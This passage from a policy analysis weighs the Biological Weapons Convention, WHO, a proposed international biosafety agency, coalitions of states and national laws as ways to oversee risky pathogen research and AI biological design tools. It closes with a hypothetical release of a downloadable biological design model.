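The science and technology mechanism is the part of the draft that matters most for AI, and scientists have already held a trial of it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the trial, which had two stages because BWC members were considering a two-stage body. Experts from any member state would first discuss a topic, and a smaller group would then examine it more closely. The organisers held the open stage online in November 2023. For the second stage, in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024, they invited 38 participants from 32 countries and chose AI as the topic.

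After three briefings, the participants split into two groups. Both considered how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. Protein design seemed the most immediate concern, because someone could use it to create toxins or infectious proteins. But making a weapon from an AI-generated design still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. The participants noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop an AI-designed bioweapon. Some worried that attention to AI would distract from older threats that might be easier to carry out.

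They also discussed how AI could help the BWC, for example by summarising members' declarations or picking out suspicious patterns in purchases and publications. They doubted that such monitoring could determine anyone's intent, a difficulty that inspectors would also face in a laboratory.

One of their technical judgements was soon out of date. In February 2024 they wrote that design tools did not scale up to systems as complex as viruses. In August 2026 the working group's chair told delegates about recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. A review conference held every five years would have missed the whole change, which is a strong argument for a body that reports annually, as the current draft proposes.

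The exercise also showed that scientists from countries with poor relations can produce a joint text. The two rapporteurs from outside the organising institutions' home countries came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and from Argentina. But the meeting was private and did not try to make recommendations, the step at which national interests would be most likely to prevent agreement. A real version would advise governments and would not oversee laboratories or AI developers.

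### A new agency

In September 2020 Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety to give the BWC the organisation it lacks. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Under the plan Kazakhstan presented to BWC members in August 2021, the agency would collect mandatory yearly declarations and "create a system of checks and guarantees" to keep biotechnology peaceful. It would also promote common safety standards, work towards universal export controls and coordinate emergency help.

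Mandatory declarations would count as oversight, although the wording on checks doesn't specify whether inspectors could enter a laboratory uninvited. A UN register of scientific discoveries with possible military uses would be the easiest feature to extend to AI. It could include design tools as well as experiments. The register might also help attackers find useful research, so the agency would have to restrict access.

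In 2022 other experts called for international bodies focused on pathogen research, including an International Pandemic Pathogen Agency. These ideas, like the institution that Lentzos, Koblentz and Rodgers proposed that year, are closer to the case for WHO than to Kazakhstan's proposal because they start from what laboratories do rather than from a weapons treaty.

Patrick and Barton consider Kazakhstan's proposed agency a "heavy diplomatic lift" because the United States, China and Russia would all have to agree to it. Countries that struggle to finish a working group's report are unlikely to found an inspectorate. Supporters can answer that attitudes sometimes change after a shock. The IAEA adopted stronger inspection rules in 1997, after the discovery of secret nuclear programmes in Iraq and North Korea, and 153 countries had signed up to them by 2021. COVID-19 has not had a comparable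 effect on the oversight of biology. As of September 2025, five years after Tokayev's speech, the BWC still had no implementing organisation.

NTI founded the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent organisation that works mainly on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis. IBBIS needed no treaty or consent from rival governments, which is largely why it was set up while Kazakhstan's proposed agency was not. It offers companies free software for screening DNA orders. In WHO's monkeypox scenario, the cheap synthesis company outside the industry consortium could have used such software without building its own system.

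IBBIS cannot make a company screen its orders, and a careful attacker would choose the companies most likely to refuse. Governments could write a screening standard into national law and enforce it, with IBBIS supplying the technical work, but customers could still order from countries that had no such law. IBBIS's work bears on AI at the point where a digital design becomes physical DNA, and it has no authority over the developers of design tools.

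### A coalition of willing states

Koblentz and Lentzos published their "Plan B" in November 2022, shortly before the BWC's review conference. They thought the treaty still covered genome editing and newer biotechnology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *A Plan B to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2022) summarises their criticism that the mechanisms for updating the BWC were no longer fit for purpose. They wanted committed countries to explore "minilateral" strategies, meaning cooperation within a smaller group, to improve biorisk management. Events over the next four years have supported their criticism of the BWC's mechanisms more than they have refuted it.

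Patrick and Barton recommend that governments keep working within the BWC while a like-minded group goes further. Their main model is a partnership that 40 states and the European Union formed in 2018 after chemical attacks in Syria. Its members share information about those responsible for chemical attacks, impose sanctions on them, and try to bring them to justice. A biological version could punish violations that the Security Council would never agree to condemn. But it would depend on good evidence, and states outside the group would have little reason to trust evidence that its members had gathered by themselves.

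A coalition also leaves out the states that worry its members most. According to US government assessments, Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programmes, and neither would join a group set up to expose such programmes. Supporters usually reply that a coalition can still influence outsiders. Patrick and Barton cite the Financial Action Task Force, which the United States and its allies created to fight money laundering, as an example of a selective group with high ambitions. Countries that want access to foreign banks have reason to care about its standards. A coalition on biology could similarly require outsiders to follow safety rules if they want its members' research grants or access to their DNA suppliers. This would put pressure on an ordinary university in a country outside the group, but probably not on a secret military laboratory.

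Coalitions can also make the universal talks harder. The most established example in this field is the Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could help make biological weapons. Governments that cannot buy what they want tend to see these controls as discriminatory, and disputes over refused exports are among the hardest problems in the BWC working group. Countries considering Plan B would have to weigh faster progress among themselves against more resentment in the Geneva talks.

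For AI, the value of a coalition would depend on which countries joined. A few governments could agree on common tests for biological models before release if they included every country with leading developers. But if developers in even one country outside the coalition published capable models for anyone to download, users in member countries could still get them.

### Proposals aimed at AI

Proposals about AI itself are spread across all these institutions. Patrick and Barton want national and international guardrails to stop terrorists from using AI to design biological weapons, along with laboratory standards and DNA screening. The Global Health Security Agenda's statement favours an international "AI-Bio Forum" outside the existing treaties. NTI convenes an AIxBio Global Forum that brings experts together in this way. A forum can meet quickly and include companies, which have no vote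 under the BWC, but its participants can ignore its conclusions.

The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that pathogen lists and facility inspections are increasingly inadequate now that AI has changed the field, and proposes a new framework for verification under the BWC. This argument weakens the case for reviving the 2001 protocol, which relied heavily on visits to declared facilities. It also counts against a WHO system built mainly on laboratory inspections, at least as a defence against deliberate misuse.

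The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has started to bring AI specialists and BWC diplomats together. Its *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) announced an online briefing on frontier AI in February 2026, organised with the BWC's support unit. UNIDIR has since described RAND's graded risk scale for biological design tools, which aims to identify dangerous capabilities early without restricting every tool. A BWC science body could use such a scale to decide which tools to examine first, but it would still need a government to act on a high score.

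UNIDIR also describes VERIBIO, an early attempt to use AI for verification. Researchers at two universities in Hamburg are training a model to recognise the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial plant. An unexpected change could mean that someone has replaced the declared strain with one that produces a harmful agent. The company would not have to reveal confidential details of its process, which answers one of the Bush administration's objections to the protocol. The method would work only in plants that states had declared and agreed to have monitored, so it would not find hidden ones.

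## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

One delegation can block a decision in the BWC working group, but WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly adopt new rules by vote. The value of this advantage depends on what the rules could cover, whether governments want them, whether WHO can afford to apply them, and whether they would reach AI developers.

### What WHO's Constitution allows

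The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the Assembly three kinds of instrument. Under Article 23 it can make recommendations on anything within WHO's competence, and governments may ignore them. Under Article 19 it can adopt conventions or agreements on the same matters by a two-thirds vote. An agreement binds only the countries that accept it, but every member must either accept it within 18 months or give its reasons for not doing so.

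Regulations under Article 21, by contrast, bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation before a deadline, so a government that does nothing has accepted them. When the Assembly amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, 11 countries rejected the changes and two entered reservations, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows WHO's negotiations. The amendments took effect for the others in September 2025.

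The Assembly can make regulations on only five subjects:

- quarantine and "other procedures designed to prevent the international spread of disease"
- names for diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures
- the safety, purity and potency of biological, pharmaceutical and similar products in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those products

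The first subject is the best basis for laboratory rules. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory can cross borders, so a duty to report accidents would fit fairly well, and Atanda's reporting plan could be adopted as a regulation. A rule about which experiments scientists may carry out fits less easily, because a dangerous virus in a locked freezer has not spread anywhere. Governments could argue that the surest way to stop a new pathogen from spreading is never to create it, but others could fairly reply that this turns a quarantine power into control over research.

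AI tools are even further from the list, since a downloadable model is neither a disease nor a biological product. The Assembly could probably require a government that reports an escaped organism to say whether AI helped design it, but a rule about releasing the model itself would almost certainly need an Article 19 agreement. WHO may well have broad enough powers to adopt one, because Article 2 lets it take "all necessary action" towards the highest possible level of health for everyone. But countries would have to opt in, and those with the most capable AI developers might not.

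None of these articles gives WHO a right to enter laboratories. Article 33 lets the Director-General deal directly with a country's health departments and health organisations, but only under a procedure its government has agreed to. The main penalty is in Article 7, which allows the Assembly to suspend a member's voting rights and WHO services for unpaid dues or in "other exceptional circumstances". Withdrawing health services over a laboratory violation would mostly hurt patients. All the duties fall on governments, so they would bind a company only through national law, as under the BWC.

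The legal evidence therefore supports WHO's advocates much more strongly on laboratories than on AI. They could get a reporting duty for laboratories without amending WHO's constitution or winning over every government.

### What governments have accepted

For laboratories, governments have so far used the weakest of these powers. In May 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on managing biological risks in laboratories, covering both accidental and deliberate releases. It called on members to write or update national plans, train staff and promote a culture of biosafety and biosecurity. It also asked WHO's staff to provide technical help, follow developments and convene discussions on standards. The resolution does not oblige any government to report an accident or admit an inspector. The Microbiologist reported that WHO's 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity encourages countries to take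 the resolution's risk-based approach. In September 2025 the WHO Regional Committee for the Eastern Mediterranean followed up with a draft resolution, *Strengthening national laboratory biosafety and biosecurity policies and frameworks* (2025).

The Assembly had a chance to go further in May 2025, when it adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. In a commentary for RAND, Atanda counts only two references in the agreement to laboratory biological risk management. Negotiators had many other disputes to settle, especially over access to vaccines, and may not have wanted another. Even so, governments left laboratories almost entirely out of binding rules written only a few years after a pandemic that many people suspected had begun in a laboratory. That omission is a good reason not to expect WHO oversight soon.

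The agreement is also incomplete. It cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential, and would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. The annex is relevant to AI because developers can train biological design tools on the sequences.

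*Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), a letter from scientists and campaigners to WHO's members dated 10 February, argued that the draft neglected AI and synthetic biology. Once a pathogen's sequence is widely available, nobody needs a physical sample to build the pathogen. AI systems can already generate new sequences that get past existing DNA screening. Many databases let people download sequences without logging in, and the draft did not explicitly require recipients to identify themselves or sign enforceable contracts.

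The signatories made five demands:

- binding biosafety and biosecurity contracts for everyone who receives samples or sequences, with verified identities
- mandatory reports to WHO of research that makes pathogens more harmful or more likely to cause a pandemic
- access logs at laboratories and databases, which would be accountable to WHO's members
- mandatory reports of laboratory accidents, infections and cyberattacks
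- a system for tracking samples and sequences

The second demand would give WHO a real oversight function, since scientists would have to tell it about dangerous experiments before anything went wrong. The letter has 24 signatories, 15 of which are civil society groups, including Third World Network, although Third World Network's *Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement* (2026) presents it as coming from more than two dozen scientific organisations and leading researchers. Some signatories may also want tracking because a country can't claim a share of the benefits from an anonymous user. This helps explain why the demand is controversial, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

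The talks have since moved slowly. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes four steps on which governments were converging in September. A country that detects a pathogen would identify it and assess the risk, notify WHO, share samples and sequences through authorised bodies, and attach a permanent identifier to both. The identifiers would provide part of the tracking system in the letter. None of the four steps obliges scientists to report risky research, and governments had not agreed whether to make the steps legally binding. Many developed countries wanted notification within 24 hours of identification. Some developing countries wanted to assess the risk first, and would not commit to sharing pathogens without a firm promise of benefits in return.

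After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The annex had been due at the May 2026 Assembly. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

Governments agree more readily to texts that impose no obligations. La Nación's *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU* (2026) reports that 153 countries voted in October for a non-binding UN declaration on preventing pandemics, with only the United States, Israel and Argentina against. In May the Assembly started a review of the world's health organisations, which is due to produce options for reform by May 2027. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*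 reports that members strongly supported WHO's "central convening and normative role". That role consists of bringing people together and writing standards, which is roughly what WHO already does for dual-use research.

WHO's difficulties do little to strengthen the case for the BWC. BWC talks have stalled over a similar bargain, in which some countries want controls and others want access to technology. The difficulties do more to strengthen the case for a coalition, because a small group could agree on safety rules without settling that bargain first. But the countries left out would then have even less reason to share their pathogens.

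### Membership and money

The United States and WHO disagree about whether the country is still a member. The US health department's statement *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026) announced that the withdrawal was complete on 22 January 2026. It blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its member states. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that it had paid its dues. WHO relies on that condition, because the United States still owes about $280 million for 2024–25. In May 2026 an Assembly committee agreed to suspend US voting rights a year later if the debt remains unpaid (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*), a penalty that makes sense only if the United States is still a member.

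Argentina has also announced its departure, although it set no such condition when it joined. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* explains that Argentina bases its withdrawal on the general law of treaties, and that WHO's Director-General advised against accepting it. The Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided to take no further action for now.

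These departures may not be permanent. Seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, and WHO treated them as inactive members. According to Health Policy Watch, they returned a few years later after paying a fraction of what they owed.

The financial damage is more immediate. WHO cut its base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, cites an internal document obtained by Reuters showing that WHO had 9,401 staff at the start of 2025 and lost 2,371 of them, about a quarter, within roughly six months. WHO also merged its 76 headquarters departments into 34. Published accounts do not show how the cuts affected the staff who work on dual-use research. Those staff were still producing guidance in February 2026, but an inspection programme would need many more people.

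China has only partly filled the gap. It now pays the most in compulsory dues, although its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that 17 months later there was no public record of any specific payment.

Even after the cuts, WHO has far more money than the other candidates for the role. Its base budget averages $2.1 billion a year, about a thousand times what the BWC had in 2023. Most of the money goes to other health work, but WHO also has offices around the world that a new agency would have to build. Lack of money is a reason to doubt that WHO could start inspections soon, but a poor reason to prefer the BWC or a new agency.

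The US absence is a more serious weakness, especially for AI, because many leading developers are American. If the Assembly adopted new rules, the US government would not consider itself bound by them. The BWC has the advantage of US membership, although the United States has questioned binding verification under that treaty.

### National laws and the Uganda pilot

Guidance alone does not seem to have led most countries with the most dangerous laboratories to adopt rules on dual-use research. Few had such rules in 2021, the year of the survey behind Lentzos, Koblentz and Rodgers's figure of five countries out of 23. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that just one of 27 countries had comprehensive national legislation on overseeing dual-use research. Atanda's 2025 commentary puts the number of countries with national policies at three.

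These figures do not show a fall from five to one and then a rise to three. A policy may be much narrower than comprehensive legislation, and the King's report included countries that were only planning a BSL-4 laboratory. The report also came out five months after the Framework, too soon for new laws to have followed. A fair test would repeat the 2023 count with the same definitions, ideally before WHO finishes evaluating the Framework.

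The number of laboratories is easier to track. The King's researchers counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in early 2023, up from 59 in 2021. Fifty-one were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Most of the planned laboratories were in countries with relatively low scores for governance and stability. The researchers also found 57 laboratories that described themselves as "BSL-3+", meaning BSL-3 with extra precautions for riskier work. No international guidance defines this level, and BWC members do not have to declare such laboratories. The researchers therefore asked WHO to write criteria for them, which it could do without new powers.

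The King's report also complicates the case for WHO. It observes that international organisations with broad membership and official mandates, including WHO, give biorisk management low priority, while smaller networks that care more about it lack the authority to demand changes. Giving WHO a legal duty might raise the subject's priority, but WHO has just lost a quarter of its staff and will still have urgent work on outbreaks and vaccination.

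WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* presents the Uganda pilot as a response to the convergence of the life sciences, biotechnology and AI, so the pilot addresses AI more directly than most of WHO's work in this area. But public accounts explain why WHO held the pilot without describing its design or results, so it is impossible to tell whether Uganda changed a law, set up a review committee or stopped an experiment because of it. Until WHO publishes results, the pilot shows little more than that a government was willing to try the Framework.

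### Whether WHO can reach AI developers

WHO has some expertise in AI. In September 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight* (WHO, 2026), which its specialists in research ethics, science, digital health and AI wrote together. The recommendations are for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. These groups have a lot of influence over a hospital that wants to test a diagnostic model on its patients, but less over a company that trains a protein-design model on public data, because that work may involve no patients, grant or ethics committee.

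WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* has a similar limit. Its section on AI can help a laboratory decide how staff should work with AI tools, but the developer decides what those tools can do.

At the workshop RAND held with NTI alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, about 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions looked more closely at the role of AI developers. They strongly supported "if-then" thresholds, which tie a measurable warning sign to a response fixed in advance. For example, if a model could help a novice complete a dangerous step in a test, its developer might have to restrict access. They also favoured access controls, audits and unified safety standards.

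WHO could help write the health criteria for such thresholds, because its specialists can judge how much harm a pathogen might do. It would need others to run the tests and a government to require the response. In that role, WHO would be the focal point the participants had in mind.

RAND's summary of the workshop also describes the BWC as poorly suited to AI's challenges because it predates current AI capabilities. That is a little unfair to the treaty's broad ban, but it is right about the treaty's machinery. *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, is more optimistic, arguing that AI could strengthen laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting under the convention. These uses could help governments act against weapons programmes, but they would not give the BWC any authority over the companies that build the models.

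On AI, the evidence favours those who want to start with national governments and coalitions. Governments can pass laws that bind developers directly, whereas WHO and the BWC can reach developers only by persuading governments to act.

### A hypothetical model release

Suppose a company plans to publish a capable biological design model for anyone to download. The company wants to help vaccine researchers, and its home country belongs to both WHO and the BWC. Outside scientists worry that the model could also help someone design a more transmissible virus.

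Today WHO could send the company the Framework's checklist for the private sector, ask its Advisory Group for an opinion, raise the matter with the company's home government and warn the public. The Assembly could recommend a delay, but it normally meets once a year, and a special session needs a request from WHO's Executive Board or a majority of members. The company could still release the model against this advice.

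BWC members could ask the home government how it was meeting its duties under Article IV. The convention's small support unit could arrange a briefing. A complaint to the Security Council would probably fail, even without a veto, because publishing a tool for vaccine research does not breach the convention. No new agency has been founded that could respond.

The powers that WHO's supporters want would help mainly after the release. Laboratories would have to report accidents involving organisms that the model had helped design, and inspectors could check their containment. WHO might also certify the laboratories that developers trust with their riskiest tools, but certificates are useless for a model that anyone can download. To delay the release, WHO's members would need an Article 19 agreement that made governments test such models first, which few of WHO's supporters have asked for.

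A stronger BWC would have a scientific body that could assess the model and warn governments within a year, though that might still be too late for this release. Inspectors could visit suspicious laboratories, but they could not track every copy of the model. A binding measure that spelled out what Article IV requires could do more if it required members to review dangerous models before publication.

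If Kazakhstan's proposed agency included AI models in its register, other governments would at least learn about this model in advance. Kazakhstan's proposal does not mention a power to stop a release, but the founders could give the agency one, and it would be easier to write into a new treaty than to add to an existing one. That clause would probably do the most to discourage countries with large AI companies from joining.

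For now, only the company's home government could order it to wait, and only if national law allowed that. The government would have to act before the release, because it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.
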